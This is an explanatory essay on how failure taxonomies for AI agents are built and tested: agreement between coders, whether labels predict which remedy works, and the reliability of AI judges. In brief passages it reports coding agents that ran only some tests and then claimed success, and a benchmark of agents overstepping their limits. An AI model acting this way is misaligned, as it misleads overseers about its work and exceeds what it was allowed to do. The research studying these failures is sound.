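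Merging categories doesn't always improve agreement much. Luan and colleagues' category of repeated or stalled progress already combined MAST's "step repetition" and "unaware of termination conditions", but it still had the lowest kappa of the four. Merging removes disagreements about which of two categories applies, but not about whether anything went wrong.

This merger may also combine failures that need different fixes. The instruction to make progress suits an agent that keeps repeating a failed search and should try something else. But it might make things worse for an agent that needs to stop because it has already finished the task without realising.

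A team that splits a category of 20 cases into four will have about five cases in each, which is too few to estimate agreement or test a remedy. High agreement alone doesn't justify a split. Some evidence should also come from outside the definitions, such as different remedies or outcomes for the new categories.

Until that evidence is available, a team can record the narrow categories and also publish results for the merged ones. Anyone can merge narrow labels later, but splitting merged labels would require rereading the traces.

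## Does the category predict what happens next or what will fix the failure?

Sometimes it does, but the clearest results are for very broad categories of failure, and knowing which benchmark a task came from often predicts much the same thing. A category can also be useful for predicting outcomes but useless for choosing a fix, or the reverse.

### Forecasts and remedies

Categories help predict what happens after a failure if forecasts that use them beat forecasts based only on simple facts, such as the difficulty of the task, the model and the length of the run. A difference in outcomes between categories is not enough, because it may only reflect how hard the tasks were. Suppose that, whatever went wrong, 70% of failed runs on easy tasks succeed on a second attempt and 20% on hard tasks do. If hard tasks account for 80% of the wrong plans and 20% of the tool errors, then 30% of runs with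 a wrong plan will succeed on the second attempt, compared with 60% of runs with a tool error. Someone who already knew how hard the task was could not predict the outcome any better by also knowing the category.

A label could perfectly predict which runs will fail again without showing what to change. It helps someone choose between two remedies only if the difference in their effects depends on the category, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, lithium helps with bipolar disorder but not with schizophrenia.

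Here are invented results for two teams. Each team has equal numbers of wrong plans and tool errors, and tries both remedies on both kinds of failure.

| Share of failures repaired | Team A: ask for a new plan | Team A: show the error and retry | Team B: ask for a new plan | Team B: show the error and retry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan | 50% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Tool error | 20% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

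For Team A, asking for a new plan repairs 30 percentage points more of the wrong plans than the other remedy does, but 30 points fewer of the tool errors, so the interaction (the difference between these two effects) is 60 points. Choosing the remedy by label repairs 50% of the failures, while using the same remedy for every failure repairs 35%, whichever remedy it is.

For Team B, asking for a new plan works 20 points better on both kinds of failure, so the interaction is zero. Choosing the remedy by label repairs 45% of failures, while asking for a new plan every time repairs 55%. If Team B had tried each remedy only on the category it was meant for, it would have seen repair rates of 50% and 40% and might well have concluded that its taxonomy worked.

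An interaction between category and remedy doesn't always make the category useful for choosing a remedy. If one remedy is better for both categories, but by a larger margin for one, the team should still use it every time, unless it costs more. The team should also rerun some failures without changing anything, because agents sometimes succeed on a second attempt by luck.

### Software defects and stages of development

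In 1992, Ram Chillarege and colleagues at IBM published Orthogonal Defect Classification (ODC), a taxonomy of software defects intended to support this kind of prediction. The programmer who fixes a defect records the kind of correction it needed. A "function" defect needs a design change, a "checking" defect needs a data check added or corrected, and an "assignment" defect needs a different value in the code. "Orthogonal" means that the types shouldn't overlap.

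Each type is associated with a stage of development. Function defects, for instance, point to the design stage, and assignment defects point to coding. Asking programmers for the stage directly would be simpler, but their answers would depend on intuition, and it is easier to establish what they changed.

The types then lead to a prediction about the whole project, that function defects should make up a shrinking share of what testers find as the product moves from design through testing. If that share grows late in testing, the design was probably incomplete, and the team should go back to it instead of just testing more. The programmer has already fixed the defect by the time it is labeled, so the label is useful for fixing the process that produced it.

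El Emam and Wieczorek (1998), in *The Repeatability of Code Defect Classifications*, used kappa to check whether people assign the types consistently to defects found in a development project's code inspections. They found the scheme "in general repeatable", examined which categories people confused, and suggested an improvement. Falessi and Cantone (2006), in *Exploring Feasibility of Software Defects Orthogonal Classification*, mention one other study that had used kappa on ODC by then, Henningsson and Wohlin (2004).

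Good agreement on defect type doesn't extend to the rest of the scheme. ODC has eight attributes, each with its own categories, and some are easier to assign than others, according to the software engineering blog Shape of Code. The attribute for a defect's impact on the customer has 13 categories. Rahman and Elder (2019) had 89 raters apply the defect types in a new setting, to defects in the scripts that companies use to set up their computer systems.

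To test whether a defect type points to the right stage, which kappa can't show, a company could strengthen design reviews in some projects and not in others. If the types are right, function defects should fall in the projects with better reviews, and by more than assignment defects do.

### Trying every remedy on every failure

Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, ran something close to the two-by-two test for AI agents. They tested four models on nine benchmarks in more than 700,000 runs. Between runs of the same task, they changed one thing at a time: the model, its written guidance, the software around it, or its budget of time and text. For any failed run, they could then check how the same task had gone under each possible remedy.

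They labelled failures by the earliest decisive error and froze the labels before looking at how the remedies had done, so the outcomes couldn't influence the labels. They also decided in advance which remedy each of their eight categories called for, apart from one that had a single case. The rest form three groups:

- Procedural failures, where the agent had the information it needed but broke a required step or rule. The remedy is a "skill", a written guide to that kind of task.
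- Execution failures, where a tool call or program failed, the agent acted on the wrong item, or it gave its answer in an unacceptable form. The remedy is software that shows the agent its errors and allows up to three retries.
- Capability failures, where the model reasoned badly, lacked a fact or declined to answer. The remedy is a stronger model.

The main comparison used 748 failures by a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded under each remedy, with the matched remedy in bold.

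| Remedy | Procedural (53) | Execution (428) | Capability (267) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run again unchanged | 9.4% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Skill | **20.8%** | 18.4% | 1.5% |
| Error feedback and retries | 9.4% | **33.5%** | 0.4% |
| Larger budget | 3.8% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Stronger model | 37.7% | 48.2% | **65.5%** |

Jin and colleagues compared each matched remedy with the average of the other three, excluding the unchanged rerun. The matched remedy did better than that average by 9.58 points for execution failures (95% interval 4.77 to 13.93) and by 64.54 points for capability failures (58.68 to 70.16). For procedural failures the difference was 3.77 points, but the interval included zero (−5.66 to 14.47), so there was no clear gain.

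Beating the average of the alternatives is a fairly lenient test, because one bad alternative lowers the average. A larger budget did almost nothing for execution failures, which made error feedback look better by comparison. The stronger model beat error feedback on execution failures by 14.67 points and was the best remedy for all three groups. A developer who could always switch to the stronger model would not need the labels to choose among these remedies.

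Jin and colleagues point out that a stronger model replaces the agent instead of repairing it. The distinction is reasonable, since cost or privacy keeps many teams from switching models. Among the remedies that keep the same model, the results look more like Team A's. Error feedback beat the skill by 15.1 points on execution failures, and the skill beat error feedback by 11.3 points on procedural ones. But the evidence for the procedural result is weak. It comes from one benchmark, where the skill repaired 11 of 53 runs and error feedback repaired five, no more than rerunning the agent unchanged.

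The test may also have been unfair to the skill, which was a few lines written by a person. Another skill in the same study scored about three points higher on that benchmark overall.

### How good were the labels?

Jin and colleagues checked their labels more thoroughly than most, and some of the checks gave poor results. A language model had assigned 305 labels on a benchmark of research-level mathematics, using a method modelled on *AgentRx*. When a different model labelled the same failures, the two agreed on 73% of them, but kappa was only 0.08 because both chose "reasoning" for most. Jin and colleagues rightly excluded that benchmark from every analysis that depended on labels.

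The researchers also checked 200 of the other labels. An AI assistant proposed a label for each failure without seeing the original label, and one of the researchers reviewed the proposals and accepted every one, so this is closer to a comparison of two automatic labellers than to a human check. The new labels matched the old ones in 119 of 120 cases on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, but in only 37 of the 80 cases where the labels relied on logged errors or the benchmarks' own scoring records.

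Many of those disagreements don't affect the choice of remedy. If one labeller says a tool call failed and another says the answer had the wrong form, the remedy is error feedback either way. The check could determine a cause in 63 of the 80 cases, and in 51 of those both labels led to the same remedy. So the broad groups were reasonably reliable, even though the fine categories were not.

Jin and colleagues then simulated the effect of these mistakes by redrawing every label 2,000 times at the error rates they had found. The gain for execution failures stayed at about 10 points. The gain for capability failures fell from 64.5 to 34.8 points but was positive in every simulation.

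The labels also cover only 56.5% of the failures in the wider set they came from, which included all four models. Failures without a label were harder to repair. Error feedback repaired 5.4% of them, compared with 16.8% of the labelled ones, and changing the model repaired 19.4%, compared with 30.7%. The repair rates for labelled failures would therefore overstate the rates for failures in general.

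### Is the category just the benchmark?

The 64.54-point gain for capability failures is the most impressive number in the study but probably the least informative about the categories. All 267 of these failures come from SimpleQA, where the model has to answer from memory. The study labelled wrong answers as missing knowledge and refusals as abstention. Both labels call for a stronger model, so almost every failure on that benchmark got the same remedy, which someone could have chosen knowing only that the task came from SimpleQA. The stronger model answered about 68% of all SimpleQA questions in the same setting, close to the 65.5% of failures it repaired.

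Most of the other benchmarks have the same problem. Nearly all the labelled failures on the spreadsheet benchmark were execution errors, and every labelled failure on SQuAD, a reading comprehension benchmark, was an answer in the wrong form. The remedy on SQuAD targets almost exactly what the label describes, since the software requests another answer whenever one is missing or badly formatted, so it isn't surprising that the remedy helps with these failures.

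Jin and colleagues separated the category's effect from the benchmark's by looking at the two benchmarks where several categories occurred. They predicted which remedies would help, first from the benchmark and model alone and then with the category added. Adding the category improved AUPRC, a measure of ranking that focuses on finding the successes, by 7.0 points. It improved AUROC, the chance that the predictions rank a random success above a random failure, by only 0.8 points, which could be luck. The category seems to add a little predictive information beyond the benchmark.

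A simpler distinction may work nearly as well as the taxonomy. Jin and colleagues also sorted failures by whether the trace contained a visible error, such as a rejected tool call. On SQuAD, error feedback rescued 76.9% of the failures with a visible error and 1.3% of the rest. On a benchmark where the agent searches Wikipedia, the figures were 24.2% and 1.5%. On spreadsheets they were much closer, at 21.5% and 17.4%. The agent fixed about two thirds of the spreadsheet errors it responded to, but only about a fifth of those runs ended with a correct workbook, because something else was usually wrong.

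The study also includes an accurate forecast that doesn't help with a decision. Jin and colleagues used the agent's behaviour in its first attempt to predict which failures error feedback would rescue, with an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.796 for knowing only the benchmark. But adding error feedback only after a failure would reach 42.1% success, barely more than the 41.6% from using it every time, and would use 68% more text because the first attempt has to run before anyone can tell whether it failed.

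A system that predicted the type of failure before the run and chose a remedy to match scored 40.1%, while giving every task the same skill and error feedback scored 45.3%. A method that used no failure categories did improve results. It tried 20 tasks from each benchmark with both models and kept whichever model did better. This scored 57.4% and cost 36% less than always using the strongest model, which scored 53.5%.

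### Would any checklist do?

Cemri and colleagues' system, AdaMAST, has a language model read an agent's traces and write a taxonomy for that agent. The agent or its developers then use the taxonomy as a checklist.

Before release, the taxonomy has to pass an agreement test. Four AI judges label five traces that weren't used to build it, discuss their labels and develop a shared set of rules. The taxonomy passes if their average kappa is at least 0.75 for the broad group each failure belongs to and they can label at least 70% of what they find. If it fails, the system edits the categories and tries five more traces, for up to five rounds. But kappa from five traces is very noisy, and stopping at the first pass makes it more likely that the taxonomy passes by luck.

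Comparison with human experts is a harder test. Cemri and colleagues had four AI judges label 117 of the traces that experts had annotated for TRAIL. The judges' agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, was 0.682 using the induced AdaMAST taxonomy and 0.516 using TRAIL's hand-written categories. The judges therefore matched the experts more closely with the induced categories than with the ones the experts had used. But this comparison uses only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system errors). For TRAIL's 20 specific categories, kappa was about 0.34. The 0.682 figure also depends on counting a label if any one of the four judges applied it. Requiring two judges lowers it to 0.500, and the paper gives no figure for the hand-written categories under that rule.

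The checklist of failure modes is more relevant evidence because of its effect on agents. Cemri and colleagues gave two agents the same 50 programming tasks. The agents paused at set points to look for mistakes, with or without the checklist.

| What the agent used | First agent: tasks solved, one run | Second agent: tasks solved, three runs |
|---|---|---|
| No added reflection | 25 of 50 (50%) | 96 of 150 (64.0%) |
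| Free-text reflection | 30 of 50 (60%) | Not tested |
| MAST, a fixed taxonomy | 34 of 50 (68%) | 101 of 150 (67.3%) |
| The induced taxonomy | 35 of 50 (70%) | 106 of 150 (70.7%) |

For the first agent, the induced taxonomy beat MAST by one task and free-text reflection by five. Both margins are too small to be sure of. For the five-task margin, the usual test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.06 even in the best case, where the induced taxonomy solved every task that free text solved and five more. The second agent's results point in the same direction but have no free-text comparison.

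Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the categories. Two versions of an agent answered 133 difficult questions about documents. Both paused to check and repair their work, but only one had the taxonomy. The version with the taxonomy answered 69 questions correctly, including 20 that the other got wrong. The other answered 59 correctly, including 10 that the first got wrong. The p-value for this difference is about 0.10, which is weak evidence that a checklist adds to the benefit of pausing.

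This still doesn't show that the agent needs *these* categories. A direct way to find out is to give it a checklist written for something else. AdaMAST's taxonomies for different domains overlap very little, so a borrowed one should be a poor fit. (The average overlap rises from 14% to 50% when Cemri and colleagues reduce the taxonomies to common problems such as looping or running out of context, so part of the difference is in the detail.)

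One study tested taxonomies borrowed from other domains in two settings. In one, a language model redesigned a system of agents after reading a diagnosis of its failures. With the matching taxonomy, the redesigned system answered 37.8% of a set of science questions correctly. With taxonomies from mathematics and competitive programming, it answered 35.6% and 33.3%. This is the order we would expect, but with only 40 questions in the set, the gaps amount to one or two questions.

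In the other setting, an AI judge picked the best of five recorded attempts at each of 89 computing tasks, for three different agents. With a taxonomy written for such tasks, the success rates were 73.0%, 72.4% and 87.6%. With a taxonomy from olympiad mathematics and science problems, which included errors in counting combinations, they were at least as high, at 74.2%, 72.4% and 88.8%. Cemri and colleagues explain that the selection procedure relies heavily on general features of the trace, such as the number of error messages, and can ignore unhelpful categories. That seems right, so these gains are poor evidence that the categories are valid.

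Cemri and colleagues also tested whether giving the feedback as categories matters. When they redesigned agents for a set of 30 mathematics problems, accuracy was 56.7% with categories, 61.1% with a prose summary of the same diagnosis, and 56.7% with raw extracts from the traces. These differences are within the noise. They accept this, and argue that the benefit comes from inducing a taxonomy once and reusing it for many traces and purposes.

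The largest test compared redesigned systems on 655 olympiad problems. The system redesigned using the induced taxonomy reached 91.9% accuracy, compared with 89.5% using MAST and 87.9% using free-text reflection. The number of problems makes each score precise, but each comes from a single redesign, and results vary between redesigns. When Cemri and colleagues repeated the comparison five times on another benchmark, the induced taxonomy's advantage ranged from zero to 7.3 points.

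None of these experiments tested what happens when agents are told a wrong category from the same taxonomy. If they recovered just as often, the benefit would come from being prompted to look again.

### Mistakes in runs that succeed

A common failure mode may not predict failure, because agents that succeed also make mistakes. In one set of 150 programming runs, 34% failed. Cemri and colleagues found that in 61 of these runs, agents ran only some of the tests and reported success. This was the most common failure mode, but 41% of those runs failed, which is not much higher than the overall rate. Agents made changes unrelated to the fix in only 12 runs, but 11 of those failed, making this mode a much better predictor. Task difficulty could explain part of this, since each task appears three times and the 12 runs could come from as few as seven tasks.

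Cemri and colleagues also gave language models a trace and asked whether the run had succeeded. Giving the models the taxonomy made little difference compared with giving them no information about past failures. One model's accuracy on mathematics was 90% without the taxonomy and 90% to 92.5% with it, depending on how many traces the taxonomy came from, but its accuracy on computing tasks fell from 84% to between 80% and 82%. (These figures average the accuracy for successful and failed runs.) When the models had to go through the categories one at a time, accuracy on mathematics dropped by 13 to 24 points. The models found real mistakes in successful runs and concluded that the runs had failed.

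*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* addresses this problem by labeling successful runs too. Its taxonomy comes from 3,211 debates in which several agents discussed a question and ended with a wrong answer. The researchers also checked its coverage unusually well. They had people describe what went wrong in 200 of the debates before seeing the taxonomy, then matched the descriptions to it. Of the errors described, 93.4% fit a specific category and 98.1% fit one of the six broad groups. The 200 debates came from the failures used to build the taxonomy, so this check doesn't show how well it covers new ones.

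Of 500 successful debates labelled for errors, 91.2% contained at least one. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The large differences were in how the agents dealt with errors. "Premature consensus", where agents agree before checking the evidence, appeared in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, and "persistent wrong framing" in 60% and 8%.

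These gaps are probably overstated. When labelling failed debates, the model was told that they had failed and asked to explain why, but it wasn't told the outcome of the successful ones. Some of the definitions also partly include the outcome, since a group that ends with the right answer can hardly have kept the wrong framing throughout.

A second dataset in the same paper avoids most of these problems. It has 152 pairs of debates, each with one correct and one incorrect debate on the same question, so difficulty can't explain a difference within a pair. An AI judge labelled both debates without knowing the outcome, using definitions that didn't depend on the right answer. It found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. The two other failures it looked for, which both involve agents leaving a disagreement or an "I don't know"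 unresolved, were also split almost evenly. The labels were therefore almost no help in predicting whether a debate reached the correct answer. It's hard to say how much of the difference from the first dataset came from hiding the outcome, matching the questions or rewriting the definitions.

This qualification applies to the paper's early-warning models, which use only the agents' answers and stated confidence to predict, after each round of a debate, whether one of these three failures will begin in the next round. For premature consensus, the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.70 for a simple model that used only the round number and how divided the answers were. For unresolved disagreement, it was 0.78 compared with 0.72.

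The best result, 0.96, was for agents that say they don't know and never recover. But the researchers report that a much simpler rule, which gives a warning whenever an agent says it doesn't know, does about as well. The rule catches more of these failures than their model does (92% versus 74%), but fewer of its warnings are correct (74% versus 88%).

These models predict whether a label will apply, not whether the answer will be wrong. The labels were about equally common in correct and incorrect debates, so even a perfect warning of premature consensus would barely help predict whether the agents were about to get the question wrong. The researchers suggest a different response to each warning, such as checking the evidence before agents settle on an answer, but they didn't test whether any of them improves the final answers.

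## What is being measured when an AI model assigns the categories?

An AI judge's labels depend on what went wrong in each run, the judge's prompt, the information it receives and the rules for choosing between categories. Changing the prompt, information or rules can greatly change the measured failure rate, even if the agents behave as before.

Most teams collect the failed runs and send each trace to a language model, called the judge, with a list of defined categories. The judge returns one or more labels, and the team counts them and compares the results across systems. MAST's developers also built an AI judge to apply their categories. In *UniACE* (2026), the judge sees error messages as well as the trace, along with the reasoning from the evaluation that marked the run as failed. In *MCP-Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of tool use, the judge has 11 categories and sees a reference trace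 containing the evidence the agent needed.

The way labels are converted to percentages also affects comparisons between models. *UniACE* reports each category as a share of all the labels a model received. If a model has 40 tool errors, 40 planning errors and no others, tool errors make up 50% of its labels. If the next version still makes 40 tool errors but only 20 planning errors, that share rises to 67%.

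### What different kinds of agreement establish

Agreement between two people shows that the definitions are clear enough for people to apply consistently. An AI judge may still apply them differently, so someone has to compare its labels with people's. If the judge and one person disagree, the category may be too vague or the judge may be misapplying it, and it takes a second person to tell which. Agreement between two AI judges shows that the labels don't depend much on the choice of model, but both models could be making the same mistake.

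These comparisons can give very different results. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, 2026) studied how a model's reasoning changes when engineers store its numbers at lower precision to save memory. Two people labelled 300 outputs using six categories and agreed with a kappa of 0.906. An AI judge labelled 30,000 outputs. To check the judge at scale, the researchers ran two separate judge passes on a sample of 600 outputs, and the passes agreed on 71.3%.

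One of the categories is "confidence snowballing", in which an early error spreads through otherwise correct reasoning. The two people agreed on it perfectly, but the two judge passes agreed on none of 36 cases. Oladri and colleagues say they have less confidence in this category, yet one of their main findings is that it fell from 15.8% to almost zero in one model at the lowest precision. The kappa of 0.906 doesn't support that finding, because the finding is based on labels the judge assigned.

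They also warn that two judges may share a blind spot. AdaMAST's release test could miss this because it only requires AI judges to agree with each other. Judges don't always agree well, either. In *Grounded Deliberations Help Multi-Robot Teams Collaborate on High-Stakes Tasks* (2026), two judges agreed 80% of the time on whether a run involved "wrong reasoning", but kappa was only 0.17.

### Half the failures fit two categories

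Beesetty tested all three kinds of agreement on one category. He had set out to compare how twelve models fail at mathematics in eleven languages. The models attempted 22 word problems, each in several languages. After he excluded technical faults, 2,316 records remained, of which 1,546 were wrong answers. A single AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, read each solution with the question and the correct answer, and quoted any evidence it found for each failure mode.

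He was mainly interested in "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a required part of the problem and later drops or misuses it. Another category, "reasoning drift", covers solutions that are correct until a later step introduces an error that spreads. A model that notices a discount and then forgets to apply it could easily fit both. The judge found evidence for these two categories and no others in 761 of the failures, almost half.

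Each failure could have only one label, so the classifier tested the categories in a fixed order and stopped at the first match. When it tested collapse first, every failure with any evidence of collapse received that label, so collapse accounted for 76.4% of failures. When it tested collapse last, only failures with no evidence for another category were left, so collapse accounted for 26.4%. The 50-point difference consists of failures with evidence of both collapse and at least one other category. Collapse is the most common failure in three of the six orders that can give different results, and drift is the most common in the other three.

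Beesetty originally tested collapse first, and it came out as the leading failure in all twelve models. He withdrew that claim and reported the share of failures with any evidence of collapse, which ranged from 50.0% to 90.2% depending on the model. These figures don't depend on the order of the tests, but they do depend on whether the judge recognises collapse correctly.

The same problem affected Prejzner's (2026) study of tool use in Polish, *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not*, which lists assigning failure labels in order of priority among four artifacts that shaped its conclusions. Anyone who has stored the evidence for each category can check for this by rerunning the classifier in a different order, which takes very little effort.

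### Was it the category, the instrument or the model?

To check the judge, Beesetty had a native speaker of each language review solutions, 179 in all. (He reviewed the Telugu ones himself.) The reviewers first decided whether each answer was correct, and on this they agreed with the judge almost perfectly (kappa = 0.932). For the 142 answers they considered wrong, they also decided whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

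| | Person: collapse | Person: not collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: not collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142, or 50.7%. The judge said yes to 94 and the people to 52, so the agreement expected by chance is

*P*e = (94/142 × 52/142) + (48/142 × 90/142) = 0.457

and kappa is (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), which comes to 0.093 without rounding. In other words, the judge's label barely helped predict the person's. People found collapse in 40% of the solutions where the judge had found it, and in 29% of those where it hadn't.

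This could mean that nobody can apply the category consistently, or that the judge applied it differently from people. Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 solutions, and they marked 21 as unclear. On the other 121, the kappa between the two groups of people was 0.659, while the kappa between the judge and either group was at most 0.094. People could therefore apply the category fairly consistently, at least when they had the same short definition and example.

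He then gave Claude Sonnet 5 the instructions that the people had received. The model also marked some solutions as unclear, which left 106 to compare. On those solutions, its kappa with the second group of people was 0.636, compared with 0.147 for the original prompt. Its kappa with the first group was lower, at 0.537. The model's labels under the two sets of instructions had a kappa of only 0.197 with each other, even though the model and the text were the same.

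So the model could apply the category, and most of the problem came from the instrument, meaning the prompt and the form of answer it asked for. Beesetty identified four differences between the two sets of instructions:

- The original prompt counted parts of the problem that the model had "noticed or invented", while the people's instructions mentioned only parts it had noticed.
- The original prompt asked for evidence of every failure mode in every solution, which may have encouraged the judge to find something. The people answered one yes/no question.
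- Only the people had an example.
- The original prompt told the judge to compare the solution with the reference answer.

He changed all four at once, so we can't tell which mattered most. The first widens the category, so the original judge and the people were partly measuring different things under the same name. In Wallach and colleagues' terms, the definition and the instrument both differed, and the kappa of 0.093 reflects both differences.

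A team that compared the original judge only with a second AI model would have seen modest agreement and had no reason to suspect the prompt. Beesetty gave the original prompt to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose kappa on the 121 solutions was 0.333 with the original judge but no more than 0.090 with either group of people.

None of this proves the people were right. They all saw the same example and may have learned the same narrow reading of the category from it. Dropping the unclear cases also raised their kappa, which falls to 0.467 if every "unclear" counts as a yes.

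### When the test is wrong

The original judge found collapse in 66.2% of the 142 solutions, while the first group of people found it in 36.6%. The judge seems to report collapse too readily. Beesetty found that many of the solutions responsible for the gap came from two versions of one problem.

The problem is to find what percentage of a group of puppies have spots. In English, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 of his puppies are spotted and the answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots on Ibrahim's puppies, so their readers would count only the other 99 spotted puppies and answer 11%. No model gave the expected answer of 89% in either language.

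The sample included 32 solutions to these mistranslated problems. The judge labelled 27 of them as collapse, while one group of people labelled four that way and the other labelled eight. One reviewer noted that the model had counted Ibrahim's puppies as unspotted because the question didn't mention their spots. In a table of failure rates by language, the translation error would have looked like a weakness in how models reason in Bengali.

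If we leave out this problem in every language, the judge's rate is 56.5% and the people's is 48.2%, so most of the apparent bias disappears. But kappa rises only to 0.180, because the judge and the people still disagreed about which solutions had collapse, even though they found it about equally often.

An earlier check, made when reviews of only six languages had come back, missed the gap. The judge's rate was 62.1% and the human reviewers' rate was 58.6%. Those six languages happened to be the ones in which the models did best. A human check can therefore be reassuring just because it leaves out the difficult cases.

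Prejzner's study had a similar problem. On some tasks, the scoring software failed any run that used a tool, even though the prompt hadn't prohibited tools. Prejzner points out that this penalized one model for disobeying an instruction it was never given. An AI judge that trusted those scores would have had to explain a failure that wasn't the model's fault.

### Wording and missing information

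Small changes to a definition can also have effects that are hard to predict. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge to label about 6,000 runs in which leading models had failed hard tasks. The researchers first had two separate groups of people label 182 failed runs using 18 candidate categories, with a pooled kappa of 0.66. They then adjusted the judge's definitions over 14 rounds to bring its labels closer to the people's.

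One category was "agent timeout", for runs that end because the agent runs out of time or steps. With the original short definition, the judge's kappa with the human labels was 0.48. The researchers also tried a longer definition, in which they told the judge to give timeouts priority over categories about the content of the agent's work. With this version, the judge never assigned "agent timeout", and kappa fell to zero.

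Shi and colleagues also found that asking about one category at a time gave worse results than having the judge pick up to three from the full list. Sunkavalli's results for essay scoring would suggest the opposite, and Beesetty's judge did better with a single yes/no question. No one format seems to work best everywhere, so each team has to test its own.

The final judge had a pooled kappa of 0.51. This is probably slightly too high, because Shi and colleagues used the same 182 runs to adjust the definitions and to score the result. They sensibly report separate rates only for the six categories where the judge's kappa was at least 0.5. They group the rest under "others", including timeouts, although an error message often identifies a timeout.

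Faulty tests may also have caused some of the 6,000 failures. When people reviewed the hardest candidate tasks for a new benchmark in the same project, they rejected roughly a third as broken. The taxonomy originally had a category for tests that require something not in the instructions. The researchers left it out of the judge's list because the human coders didn't agree well enough on when it applied, so the judge had to give those failures a different label or none.

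A judge can't use a category without the information that defines it. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied how agents cope when the same tools come with different but equivalent definitions. Software labeled each failure with one of seven modes, based on the first rule in a list that applied. To audit these labels, the researchers removed them from 150 failed runs and had three language models assign one of the seven modes to each run.

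At least two of the three models agreed on 88% of the runs, but two of the seven categories were never chosen by any model. One was for agents that break the required steps of a transaction, and the other was for agents that make a call the system rejects and then can't recover. The software recognised both from technical flags, which Liu and colleagues had removed along with the labels.

The software had put 45 of the 150 runs in those two categories. Only 18 runs had no majority label, so in at least 27 of the 45, most of the models must have agreed on a different label from the software's. For runs in the other five categories that had a majority label, the software and the majority agreed 77% of the time. The researchers say they use the labels only to compare overall patterns, not to interpret individual runs.

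Judges given only what a system wrote have similar trouble. *MAESTRO* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that kept producing the correct answer in a loop but never submitted it. A judge that isn't told the run failed to finish may count it as a success. Judges can also disagree when given the same response and definitions. When another system replied that its tools couldn't answer the question, one judge labelled the reply an empty prediction and another labelled it a wrong fact.

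### The case for AI judges

The most obvious reason to use AI judges is that they can label many more runs than people can. In Shi and colleagues' study, people labelled 182 runs and the judge labelled about 6,000. A failure that occurs in one run out of a hundred would appear about twice in the first sample and 60 times in the second. Without a judge, many taxonomies would have too few cases of their rarer categories for researchers to draw any conclusions about them.

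Using one judge with one prompt also means that no system happens to get a stricter coder than another, but the judge may still respond differently to different systems. In Beesetty's study, the judge was one of the twelve models. Only 10.9% of its own failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with 30.5% to 72.3% for the other models. Beesetty couldn't tell whether the judge's mistakes were really clearer or whether it had interpreted its own solutions more favourably.

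An AI judge is also easier to test than a person, who may remember a trace when labelling it again under different instructions. A model can start afresh each time, which let Beesetty separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the model.

Decent evidence suggests that AI judges can match people. Sun and colleagues compared their judge with the majority vote of four experts on failures in two-agent puzzles. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.51 to 0.73 across the four categories. For unsupported claims it was 0.71, compared with 0.40 among the experts themselves.

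That comparison favours the judge, because a majority vote cancels out some of each expert's mistakes. A rough correction assumes that yes and no are equally common and that the experts make independent mistakes. A kappa of 0.40 between experts then means that each is right about 82% of the time, and a fifth expert of the same quality would have a kappa of about 0.52 with the majority. The judge did better than that, so it may well have been more reliable than a typical expert on this category.

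In *AlphaDiana* (2026), an AI judge labelled failures using 17 error categories. Its average kappa with two people was 0.538, about the same as the two people's kappa with each other. This figure pools the yes/no decisions for all the categories, which can make a poor judge look good. Suppose one of the 17 failures occurs in 80% of runs and each of the others in 5%. A judge that always said yes to the common failure and no to the rest, without reading any traces, would have a pooled kappa of 0.59 but a kappa of zero for each separate category. Real judges are unlikely to be that bad, but ruling it out requires a separate kappa for each category.

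When kappa is calculated separately for each category, it often varies widely. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which covers coding agents that overstep their limits, the kappa between one AI judge and human labellers was 0.85 for file reading and 0.37 for following instructions, but about zero for two rarer kinds of violation. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026), an AI judge and one person labelled what agents were doing at each step, and kappa was 0.43 for retrieval, 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning. That comparison covered only 56 steps, and with only one human labeller, it can't show whether the judge or the categories caused the low agreement.

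### Can the rates be right if the labels are wrong?

As Beesetty himself points out, poor agreement on individual cases doesn't necessarily make the overall rates unreliable. Two coders can disagree about which solutions show collapse and still find it about equally often.

Suppose two systems have 100 failed runs each, and collapse occurs in 60 of the first system's runs and 20 of the second's. A judge catches 60% of the real cases and wrongly flags 30% of the other runs. Its kappa with the true labels is below 0.3 for both systems. It will report about 48 cases for the first system and 36 for the second, which puts the systems in the right order but shrinks the difference between them from 40 cases to about 12.

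The ranking is reliable only if the judge makes mistakes at similar rates for both systems. If the second system writes longer solutions and the judge wrongly flags 50% of its runs that don't have the failure, the judge will report 52 cases for it and rank it as worse. In either case, a developer can't use the overall rates to decide what to fix in a particular run.

Beesetty couldn't check whether his rankings would hold up, because people had reviewed only about 11 solutions per model. His study is also narrower than its title suggests. He worked alone, defined the category himself and tested it on school mathematics problems built from only eight templates, so other taxonomies may do better or worse. To compare systems, a team could have people label a random sample of runs from each one and check whether the judge misses failures and wrongly flags them at similar rates across systems.

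## How does a widely used taxonomy of AI agent failures fare on these tests?

MAST does best on agreement between people, although that result comes from very few traces. The evidence that its categories are distinct or predict anything is much weaker, and its developers never claimed full coverage. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* includes enough detail, even about unfavorable results, for readers to recalculate many of the figures.

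### How the developers built it

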